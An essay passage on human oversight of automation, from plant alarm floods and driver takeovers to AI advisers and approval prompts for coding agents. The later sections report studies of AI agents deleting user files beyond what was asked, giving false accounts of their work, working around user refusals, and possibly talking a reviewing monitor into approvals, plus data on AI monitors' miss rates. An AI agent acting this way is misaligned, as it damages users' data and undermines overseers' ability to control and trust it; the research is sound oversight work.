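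Matching is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally serious, a person who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time, but one who answers a random 75% of them is right only 62.5% of the time. In the example above, an operator who used matching would answer nine or ten of the 209 alarms and on average deal with less than one of the ten faults. This extrapolates far beyond the laboratory, where participants also had little to lose by ignoring an alarm.

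False alarms may affect operators even while the alarm is silent. Joachim Meyer distinguished complying with a warning system, which means acting when it sounds, from relying on it, which means carrying on with other work when it doesn't. In 2007, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested whether false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. Their participants did a tracking task and monitored a system with an automated aid. Misses mostly reduced reliance, but false alarms seemed to reduce both compliance and reliance, and did more harm to performance overall.

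Professionals at work may cope better with false alerts. In 2009 Wickens and his colleagues analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Nearly half of the alerts were false, and some control centres had many more false alerts than others. But the researchers found no evidence that controllers at the centres with more false alerts ignored true ones or reacted to them more slowly. Controllers had often begun to separate the aircraft before the alert went off.

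The controllers could see the radar, so they could check an alert quickly and did not depend on it. Many laboratory participants have no information besides the alarm. If that explains the difference, designers who can't avoid false alarms should show operators the evidence behind each alarm, and should worry most about alarms for things operators cannot see.

### Alarm floods

False alarms usually occur one at a time, but in an emergency hundreds of alarms, many of them true, may sound together. This happens because one fault disturbs temperatures, pressures and levels throughout a plant, and each has its own alarm.

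On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Over the next five hours, pumps kept sending flammable liquid into a vessel whose outlet valve had closed. The vessel overflowed into the flare system, which was not designed for so much liquid, and a pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, according to the inquiry by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. That is one every 2.4 seconds, which left them little time even to read the alarms. The control system had 2,040 alarms and gave 87% of them high priority, although many only conveyed information.

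Priorities normally help operators find the alarms that matter. Strayer and Drews explain that people can pick out a target quickly if a single feature, such as colour, distinguishes it from its surroundings. In one study they cite, air traffic controllers found conflicts faster when the display showed altitude by colour. But if nearly nine alarms in ten have the high-priority colour, it does little to help operators find the most important ones.

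Industrial guidance now sets limits on alarm rates. EEMUA 191, which a British association of equipment users first published in 1999, rates an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. For the ten minutes after a major upset, it classes up to 10 alarms as manageable, 20 to 100 as hard to cope with and more than 100 as definitely excessive. The American standard ISA-18.2, from 2009, defines an alarm flood as beginning when an operator gets more than 10 alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate falls below 5 in ten minutes. It recommends that plants spend less than 1% of the time in flood.

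Even if the two operators at Milford Haven had split the alarms evenly, each would have had about 125 in ten minutes, more than 12 times the flood limit. The limits are rules of thumb based largely on industrial experience, not measurements of human capacity. Ten alarms with one obvious cause may be easier to handle than three that point to different causes. Still, a limit of one a minute makes sense if the operator has to notice, understand, decide and act each time.

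Fewer alarms might not have been enough, though. HSE's summary of the accident, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists other causes. The control system showed the closed valve as open, and no screen gave an overview of the process that might have shown operators that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The operators had used nearly all of their five-hour time budget by the time the alarms peaked, so they needed an accurate and intelligible picture of the process much earlier.

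Engineers can reduce alarm floods by suppressing alarms that merely follow from another fault. When a pump stops, the system can silence the low-flow alarm downstream. But whoever writes such a rule decides in advance what the operator won't need to hear, and runs the same risk as the analyst who left landslides out of the search display. If a burst pipe is also reducing the flow, the operator may not find out in time.

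### When is an interruption worth its cost?

A single true alert can also do harm by interrupting other work. *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) describes a 1987 case in which an air traffic controller interrupted a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit during their preflight checklist to give them new taxiing instructions and warn of possible windshear. The crew did not resume the checklist and took off without setting the flaps. They mistook the resulting trouble for windshear and crashed. Both messages were relevant to the flight, and the windshear warning may have made the crew more likely to misdiagnose the problem.

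Interrupting people can be treated as a decision under uncertainty. The system should alert the operator now if the expected loss from waiting is greater than the loss from interrupting. If waiting carries a 10% chance of a loss of 100, which an immediate alert would prevent, and the interruption causes a loss of 5, then the expected loss from waiting is 10 and the system should interrupt. If the chance is below 5%, it should wait. The alarm with 95% hits and 2% false alarms is just below that threshold, because only about 4.5% of its alarms are real. If a fault caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, each of its alarms would be worth the interruption.

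In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Microsoft researchers Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999) describe a system for incoming email built on this principle. They start from the view that human attention is the scarcest commodity in computing. Their system uses the calendar, sounds in the office, and keyboard and mouse activity to infer the probability that the user is, for example, writing, browsing or chatting. It treats an interruption as more disruptive during some activities than others. Another program estimates each message's urgency from its text.

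Their calculation also takes into account when the user would have looked at the message anyway. In simplified form,

net value of an alert = (expected loss per minute of delay × minutes until the user would have looked) − cost of interrupting

Suppose a message has a 20% chance of being urgent, and each minute of delay causes a loss of 3 if it is urgent and 0.1 if it is not. The expected loss is then 0.68 a minute. If the user would not check for 20 minutes, the expected loss from waiting is 13.6, so an interruption that causes a loss of 5 is worthwhile. If the user will check in 5 minutes, the expected loss is only 3.4, and the system should not interrupt. Two such messages would have a combined expected loss of 6.8 over those 5 minutes, which would justify a single alert for both if the alert caused a smaller loss.

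This goes further than the usual advice to give the right information at the right time, because it specifies what makes a time right. It also helps explain alarm floods. Engineers who consider one alarm at a time can justify nearly all of them, since even a tiny chance of an explosion outweighs a brief interruption. But the two-hundredth alarm in ten minutes does much more harm than a brief interruption, because it may hide the one that matters. Horvitz and colleagues allow the disruption from an alert to grow with the number of messages in it, but they assume for simplicity that each message's value is independent of the others. That assumption fails in a plant upset, because most of the alarms have the same cause.

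The harms are hard to estimate. Someone has to assign a value to a missed meeting or a ruined reactor, and the computer has to estimate how absorbed the user is. Strayer and Drews describe experiments in which people slowed down when they alternated between adding and subtracting the same kind of digits, but hardly at all when they alternated between digits and letters. An interruption may therefore be more disruptive if it resembles the work it interrupts, and the computer can't detect that resemblance from a microphone and a calendar.

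### Who should choose the moment?

A system that withholds alerts until it judges the operator ready has taken over part of the operator's control of their own attention. McFarlane compared this arrangement with three others:

- Immediate: the interruption takes over at once, whatever the person is doing.
- Negotiated: the system announces that something is waiting, and the person chooses when to deal with it.
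- Mediated: software decides when the person can be interrupted.
- Scheduled: interruptions come at fixed times.

Thirty-six people, mostly students, played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times in different places to survive. A second task, matching coloured shapes, interrupted the game 80 times in four and a half minutes. While the shapes covered the screen, the diplomats kept falling. In the mediated version, the computer held interruptions back while many diplomats were in the air, up to a limit, and in the scheduled version it released them every 25 seconds.

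Participants saved the most diplomats when they could negotiate interruptions, and the fewest when interruptions came on a schedule. They saved no more with mediated interruptions than with immediate ones, perhaps because the number of people on the screen is a crude guide to how busy a player is. But when participants could negotiate, they put off the matching task and left more of it undone. They did it most promptly when interrupted immediately. McFarlane concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, but that immediate interruption is best where small delays matter.

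Participants also made the most wrong or useless key presses under immediate interruption, which McFarlane takes as a sign that they were less in control of the machine. Seventeen of them liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last. Their ratings of their own ability to handle interruptions did not predict their performance. A designer who lets operators choose a method should therefore ask them to try all four before choosing. These findings come from a game with independent tasks, but a plant operator's interruptions often concern the process they are already working on.

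Some moments within a task are also better for interrupting than others. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey built a system that held notifications until a breakpoint, when a person has finished one step and not yet begun the next. In their 2008 study, people who received notifications at breakpoints were less frustrated and reacted faster than people who received them immediately. Other experiments found that people resume a task sooner if they get a few seconds' notice before the interruption, probably because they use the time to note where they were.

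Office workers can usually wait for a breakpoint, but a leak gets worse in the meantime. Horvitz later proposed a compromise called bounded deferral, in which the system waits for a good moment but interrupts anyway once a maximum delay has passed. For a supervisor, the time budget sets that maximum. The operator with the falling coolant had one minute to spare, so the system could hold the alarm for at most a minute, and less if the operator might be slow to find the leak.

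### Taking back the wheel

Drivers of automated cars may have only seconds to take back control. *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation* (Goodrich and Boer, 2003) distinguishes two ways to end automatic control. If the driver can easily recognise the automation's limits, the automation can run until the driver steps in. If the limits are hard to recognise, the automation has to make them known and signal clearly when it is switching itself off. In the second case, the car issues a takeover request, usually a sound, a light or a vibration, and the driver's time budget starts with that request.

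Christian Gold and his colleagues in Munich ran one of the first simulator studies of takeover requests in 2013. Drivers who were busy with another task got a request either five or seven seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Those who had five seconds reacted sooner but generally took over less well, so a quick reaction can be a sign of a poor takeover.

By the end of 2018 there were enough such experiments for Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, to combine 129 of them, with 4,556 participants. They define takeover time as the time from the request, or from a visible hazard if there is no request, until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. The average was 2.72 seconds. The averages for individual conditions ran from 0.69 seconds to 19.79 seconds, the latter in a study where a 60-second countdown preceded the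 handover. Comparisons within the same experiment show what made the difference:

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 second |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 seconds |
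| Request by sound instead of only by light | −1.41 seconds |

The last figure comes from five or fewer studies. The researchers found no consistent effect of age, which is surprising because older people process information more slowly. Their explanation is that takeover time depends largely on how urgent drivers think the situation is. Drivers with time to spare first check the mirrors or adjust their posture. Zhang and colleagues therefore doubt that designers should aim for short takeover times. They suggest giving drivers more time by using sensors with a longer range.

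Newer work supports this. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that drivers take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for each extra second of warning. If a car warns 10 seconds ahead instead of 4, a driver would start to act 1.2 to 1.8 seconds later but still have over 4 seconds more to finish the manoeuvre.

A time budget of three or four seconds may be unsafe even though the average is 2.72 seconds, because crashes depend on the slowest drivers and some studies left out people who never responded. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent. Eriksson and Stanton argue that researchers should report the whole spread of times.

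Nearly all of the 129 experiments took place in simulators, where drivers know they can't get hurt and often have to take over repeatedly. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a Delft experiment in which each participant had nine takeovers, and every request came within a minute of the car starting to drive itself. On a real road, a driver may go for months without a request. Drivers are a full second faster on their second takeover than on their first, so real drivers could well be slower than these figures, though real danger might make them faster.

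### Touching the controls and understanding the scene

The more serious problem with takeover time is that it ends when the driver first acts. Many studies count a takeover as soon as the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of the way, and a startled driver can do either without knowing what is ahead.

In 2016 Kathrin Zeeb, Axel Buchner and Michael Schrauf found that drivers who had been reading the news or watching a video got their hands back on the wheel about as fast as other drivers, but drove worse afterwards. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites an experiment by Gold and colleagues in which surrounding traffic made takeovers slower and worse, while a spoken task slightly lowered their quality without delaying them. Measuring only how quickly drivers take over can therefore miss harm caused by distraction.

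Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter measured understanding more directly in 2017. They showed 34 people animated clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and give their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately as clip length increased to about 7 to 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator study that Natasha Merat and her colleagues published in 2014, drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to stabilise their steering.

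A driver may not need to know the speed of every car to brake for an obstacle in the same lane, but to change lanes, the driver has to know whether a car is coming up fast from behind. The time a driver needs to take over therefore depends on the manoeuvre, and a single time budget for all takeovers will be too short for some of them. Some researchers are also trying to fit the budget to the driver. *When Context Dominates* (2026) describes a simulator study that varies the hazard and the driver's mental load, and uses several kinds of sensor to look for signs that a driver is ready to take over.

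Another approach is to inform drivers before they need to take over. *Buzz Buzz* proposes vibrations that keep drivers aware of road conditions while they do other things, and that feel different from a takeover request. If this works, drivers will already understand part of the situation when the request comes. But the vibrations add to the messages competing for the driver's attention, and drivers in Victor's test-track study hit the obstacle even though reminders had kept their eyes on the road.

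At 100 kilometres an hour, the speed in the Delft simulator, a car covers about 195 metres in seven seconds. If its sensors can't recognise an obstacle from further away, the driver won't have 20 seconds to judge the traffic, whatever sound or vibration the warning uses. The car then has to be able to brake or stop safely by itself, as Bainbridge recommended for plants that can fail within seconds.

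## Can people catch the errors of AI advisers and agents?

A doctor who reads a scan with help from an AI system has minutes to decide, whereas a driver taking back control of an automated car has seconds. The doctor can also examine the same image as the system. Yet experiments show that people in the doctor's position often cannot tell the system's good advice from its bad, which suggests that timely information is not enough for control.

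### Following advice and ignoring it

Automation bias can lead people to follow a system's wrong advice or to miss problems it doesn't flag. A doctor makes an error of commission by accepting the system's wrong diagnosis, and an error of omission by overlooking a tumour that the system failed to mark. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found both kinds of error in people monitoring the instruments of a simulated flight. Participants with a highly reliable but imperfect aid missed more events than participants with no aid. Some also followed the aid's advice when it contradicted other instruments that were completely reliable.

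Following a machine's advice is often sensible. Someone who is right 80% of the time, with an adviser that is right 95% of the time, will do better by always agreeing with it than by ignoring it. But a person who always agrees catches none of the adviser's errors. To be a useful check without wasting the adviser's help, people have to recognise when it is wrong.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people worked with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses came mainly in tasks where people chose between options. Tasks such as writing tended to show gains, though few experiments tested them. The combination tended to beat both people and AI alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended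 to lower performance when the AI was better.

If that pattern holds, people will add less to average accuracy as AI systems improve. They might still be worth having if they stop the few errors that kill patients, but average accuracy can't show this because it counts all errors equally. Two studies from 2026 examine which errors people make with AI advice.

### Advice and the standard of evidence

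Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain a set of word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them chosen to mislead, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Participants could err by accepting a theme that was absent or rejecting one that was present. The advice came from the language model GPT-4, and the experimenters selected its answers so that 70% were right.

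The first group had no help. The second saw a recommendation, the third also saw an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and the fourth saw a recommendation and could explore other interpretations. The fifth used what Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven AI, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but never recommended an answer. Everyone did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

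Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but the three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion than the group without help, so they accepted a theme on less evidence. The criterion was 0.19 standard deviations lower with a bare recommendation and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. With hypothesis-driven AI it was 0.09 lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

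Accuracy can hide such a shift. Suppose a forensic analyst with a sensitivity of 1.5 examines 100 files that match a suspect and 100 that do not.

| | Matches missed | False matches | Files judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter criterion | 28 | 18 | 77% |
| Criterion lower by 0.34 | 18 | 28 | 77% |

A laboratory that checked only the percentage of correct judgments would see no difference, although ten more innocent people would be under suspicion.

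A lower criterion is not always worse because, as with an alarm threshold, the best criterion depends on how common real matches are and how much harm each kind of error does. Participants without help were cautious, so the recommendations may have moved some of them towards a better balance. The problem is that the interface changed the criterion without anyone deciding that it should. The experiment also does not firmly show that hypothesis-driven AI has an advantage over the bare recommendation, because the estimated effect of each has a standard error of 0.06.

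Participants who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling true themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no significant effect on their criterion. Benk and Miller infer that experts are just as susceptible as novices. This inference goes further than their data, which come from members of the public solving word puzzles.

Their results give designers a reason to show only the evidence for and against, without a recommendation, where a false accusation or an unnecessary operation would be the worst outcome. Participants took longer this way, averaging 48.5 seconds per puzzle with hypothesis-driven AI, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. If the same ratio held at work, a reviewer who was busy 60% of the time when given recommendations would be busy all the time without them, and the queue would grow as it did for the reviewer with 40 cases an hour.

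### Judging first and comparing afterwards

Another option is to ask the AI for an answer but not show it to the person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI advice, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues compared this with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 judgments on skin cancer, colonoscopies, fake videos, news headlines, online reviews and the likelihood that an offender would be rearrested. Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. When the advice came with an explanation, separate judgments still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons, about the same in two, and worse in three. The three worse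 results all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, in which people without help did barely better than chance and so made poor tiebreakers.

People who disagreed with the AI mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. They switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was correct and in 20% of those where it was wrong. Their sensitivity was therefore only about 0.4, compared with 3.7 for the plant alarm that was right less than 5% of the time. They were bad at telling good advice from bad, and they took too little of it, given that the AI was right in 77% of cases.

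The following table applies those two percentages to 100 cases, assuming that people are right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated.

| First judgments | Cases | Correct in the end with AI advice | Correct in the end with a tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 8 | 17 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 11 | 10 |
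| Both wrong | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 83 |

The advised person does worse than the AI alone, as in the 2024 meta-analysis. The tiebreaker does better than either, but a second person has to look at 38 of the 100 cases. In the real data, that share ranged from 22% to 49%. Berger and colleagues suggest having junior staff judge first and saving scarce experts for the disagreements.

The tiebreaker's advantage comes entirely from accepting more of the AI's correct answers. When the AI was wrong, the separate procedure was about 12 percentage points less accurate than ordinary advice, because people tend to make the same mistakes as the AI. Tiebreakers rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time. A hospital that wants the most correct diagnoses should therefore ask for judgments before showing advice. But this procedure would let more of the AI's errors through, so it is a worse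 choice if the doctor's main job is to stop them.

Berger and colleagues calculated these teams' results by pairing people's unaided answers, so nobody worked in a team. Doctors might take less care if they know that an AI, and perhaps a colleague, will also judge the case.

### Cues and interventions

These studies treat oversight as one person's response to one case, but some errors do not show up in any single case. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a wider framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a person's presence is not enough.

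On their account, oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. In monitoring, the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and gathers evidence until there is enough to justify stepping in. Monitoring can fail because the information is unavailable, because the overseer doesn't notice it, or because the overseer misinterprets it. To count as available, information must be accessible, observable and timely.

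One of their examples is an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Suppose the tool starts to miss small bleeds after the hospital buys a new scanner. Its records contain a cue, a drop in the number of scans it flags. If only the manufacturer can open those records, the cue is not accessible to the radiologist. Even with access, the radiologist may be unable to observe the change in one patient's scan, because it shows only across several hundred scans. If a report on those scans comes out every three months, it is not timely for patients who have already gone home.

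Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend at least three layers of oversight. The radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in. Developers or safety officers watch for trends and can have the tool retrained or restrict its use. Compliance officers check that everyone is meeting legal and contractual duties. A radiologist who sees something odd but cannot fix it can refer it to another layer.

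To intervene, the overseer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and an understanding of the situation. There must also be a feasible action that deals with the risk without unacceptable consequences. A radiologist who has the authority to switch the tool off, but can do so only by closing the emergency department's whole imaging system, lacks a feasible action. The conditions for monitoring are familiar from the information-processing view. However, the plant operator who could see the coolant falling but could not shut the plant down lacked authority and a feasible action.

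There is little evidence for the framework so far. Gaube and colleagues turned it into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed two overseers with overlapping duties, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can reveal gaps on paper, but not that it reduces harm in organisations that use it. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be impossible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need limits that people set in advance.

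### The approval prompt

An adviser's error does no harm until somebody acts on it, but AI agents take actions themselves. A coding agent edits files, runs programs and installs software on the user's computer, and may perform hundreds of operations in one session. Many coding agents pause before an action and show an approval prompt, which displays the proposed command and lets the user allow or refuse it. This corresponds to step 5 of the ten-step scale of automation, because the command runs only if the user approves it.

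Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Some described damage, such as an agent that wiped a whole drive, and others described weaknesses that could lead to damage. Problems with the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 reports. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching on a mode that allows every action without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not tell the user enough to decide. A few reports involved both problems.

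An uninformative prompt shows the command but not its effects. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't list the files the script will change. Other commands are so long and dense that even a programmer would need minutes to work out what they do. A designer who takes the information-processing view would call this a straightforward fault, because the user needs to know which files the command will affect and how, and the screen doesn't show this.

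The reports cannot show how often approval prompts fail, because people seldom report cases where refusing a prompt prevented damage. Problems with user review were also the least common of the three groups of contributing causes, behind mistakes by the AI model (168 reports) and failures in the software that runs its commands (218 reports).

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that changes what users learn and when they have to decide. It holds all the agent's changes in a separate area, records which files each command altered, and lets the user review the net result before making it permanent. It interrupts the user during the work only when the agent tries to open something sensitive. In the terms used for alarms and takeovers, holding the changes lengthens the time budget, because the user can still undo a deletion an hour after the agent made it. This doesn't work for secrets such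 as passwords, because a leak can't be undone, so the system asks the user before the agent reads them.

In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using this file system noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the holding area, where a user could still reject them. In 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and needed fewer answers from the user. These tests show that the user gets a chance to catch the error, but not whether tired users would spot three bad changes in a long list.

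### What users do with the prompts

Clearer prompts help only people who read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these requests are probably harmless and an attentive user would approve them too, so the figure does not prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. They may think more about a plan because it comes at a natural break and describes the task in terms they know. But they can also reject a plan because they want something different, whereas a harmless command gives them little to object to.

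Anthropic tested attention directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses another AI model to review each action blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

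Only six testers caught a command that the automated check had missed. If the testers and the check had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone, so human review added almost nothing in this test.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and had less to lose than someone whose files were at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published when announcing that the automated check would become the default for many customers. To support the change, it cites real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

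An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is more cautious. It reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. Anthropic says the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that users review important changes to live systems themselves. Under the automated check, most actions go ahead without the user's consent, which moves the user from step 5 of the scale to about step 7.

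Programmers working on their own projects describe a mixture of care and resignation. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Their answers include the following:

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 48% |
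| They skim them | 34% |
| They approve by default | 21% |
| They have become less careful over time | 34% |
| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 77% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 64% |

One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool. Another, who had three hours to deliver, planned to test whether the code ran without reading any of it. The answers suggest that many people give more attention to requests that seem riskier, which is sensible if they can recognise a risky request. But these are self-reports, and many of Anthropic's testers might have said the same before they approved the dangerous command.

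Letting people decide in advance would spare them the prompts but may not improve their decisions. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some wrote standing rules about which consequences to allow, while others decided on each action as it came up or left the review to an automated check. The standing rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. People had set most of their rules to "ask me", so they still had to decide at the moment of action, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

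Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more often, according to a report by the technology news site The Decoder on a usage study that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for beginners.

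These users may have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. If so, fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. People who allow everything in advance can't refuse individual requests, so they have to interrupt in cases where a beginner would click "no". People who dislike working with agents may have given up long before their 750th session.

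### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

The testers who caught fewer commands as they saw more prompts were probably tired or bored, and might have recovered after a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of a more lasting loss in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, where they claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who let an agent do the work get less practice at weighing evidence, considering alternatives and building up knowledge, the skills they need to recognise bad work. Someone who learns a trade with an agent from the start may never acquire these skills.

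Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about plant operators by adding a feedback loop that her plants did not have. Developers often train AI models on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, and developers count each approval as a success, training will favour agents whose plans are easy to skim. Those plans are harder to scrutinise, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the plans are sound. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

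They propose several kinds of support:

- Slowing decisions down: users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- Asking less often: the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, and software checks whatever does not need judgment.
- Measuring attention: the organisation plants known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
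- Keeping skills in use: people regularly do the work without AI, as Bainbridge wanted operators to do in each shift.
- Arranging the job: reviewers take breaks and rotate, and do not review work from whose approval they benefit.

Planting errors is the most practical of these ways to test whether oversight works, because it shows what share of errors reviewers catch, which approval figures cannot. Anthropic's experiment with the swapped command was in effect a large test of this kind, and a firm could run a smaller one on its own staff. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people try to improve it. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. Firms that sell agents may hesitate to add such features.

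The most direct evidence of lasting skill loss probably comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other things may have changed at the clinics in the same months. In programming, Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their tasks at first but understood the code less well. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is weak evidence about their ability to check someone else's work.

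All three studies concern people who use AI to do a task. None followed overseers of agents for months to see whether they caught fewer errors. It is reasonable to expect a similar loss among overseers, who may practise the task even less than the doctors did, but these studies do not show that overseeing itself causes the loss. The proposed supports are based on research into other kinds of automation, and nobody has yet shown that, used together, they preserve the skills of people who oversee agents.

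Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. This difference explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. The frequent interruptions by experienced users may be a sign that some are already learning.

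Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and fuller records will solve the problem, but point out that people rarely study explanations in detail and that explanations can be wrong. Salerno and colleagues found that 58% of their respondents wanted lasting records of what the agent had done, but 42% sometimes skipped its reasoning or read only part of it because they were short of time, tired or had too much to read.

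### When the agent supplies the information

A coolant gauge measures the coolant whether or not the automatic controller is working properly. Users of an AI agent often have no such independent source of information. The agent writes the plan, the progress reports, the explanation of each step and the final summary, and it may also write the tests meant to show that the work is correct. An error in the work can therefore carry over into the information that people would use to find it.

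The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show how often this happens once something has gone wrong. Where they could establish the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by stating that it had fixed all the bugs when it had fixed none. Zhong and colleagues describe these agents as lying, but a user who relies on a false account is equally misled whatever caused it. Most users who noticed the harm did so at once, presumably because they saw that their files were missing.

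In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. One interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, then watched it carry on another way and could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusal. Most practitioners (74%) check the changes themselves, but almost as many (67%) rely on the agent's reasoning, its logs or other traces of its work. A log that the operating system keeps is more trustworthy than the agent's own description of the same events because the log is independent of the agent.

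Anthropic made a similar distinction in its automated check. The model that reviews each action sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations. The designers were concerned that an agent could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. When they included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the check performed worse on their test cases. Without this information, however, the reviewer sometimes cannot tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

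The drone planners caught more bad suggestions when they could see the agent's reasons, but they had separate information to check those reasons against. An explanation can mislead an overseer who has no such information.

Developers increasingly use AI models to watch agents, partly because people cannot keep up. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well others can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. One important source of evidence has been the text in which many models work through a problem. It is one of the few cues that come before an action, so it can reveal a misunderstanding or an unwanted plan while there is still time to intervene.

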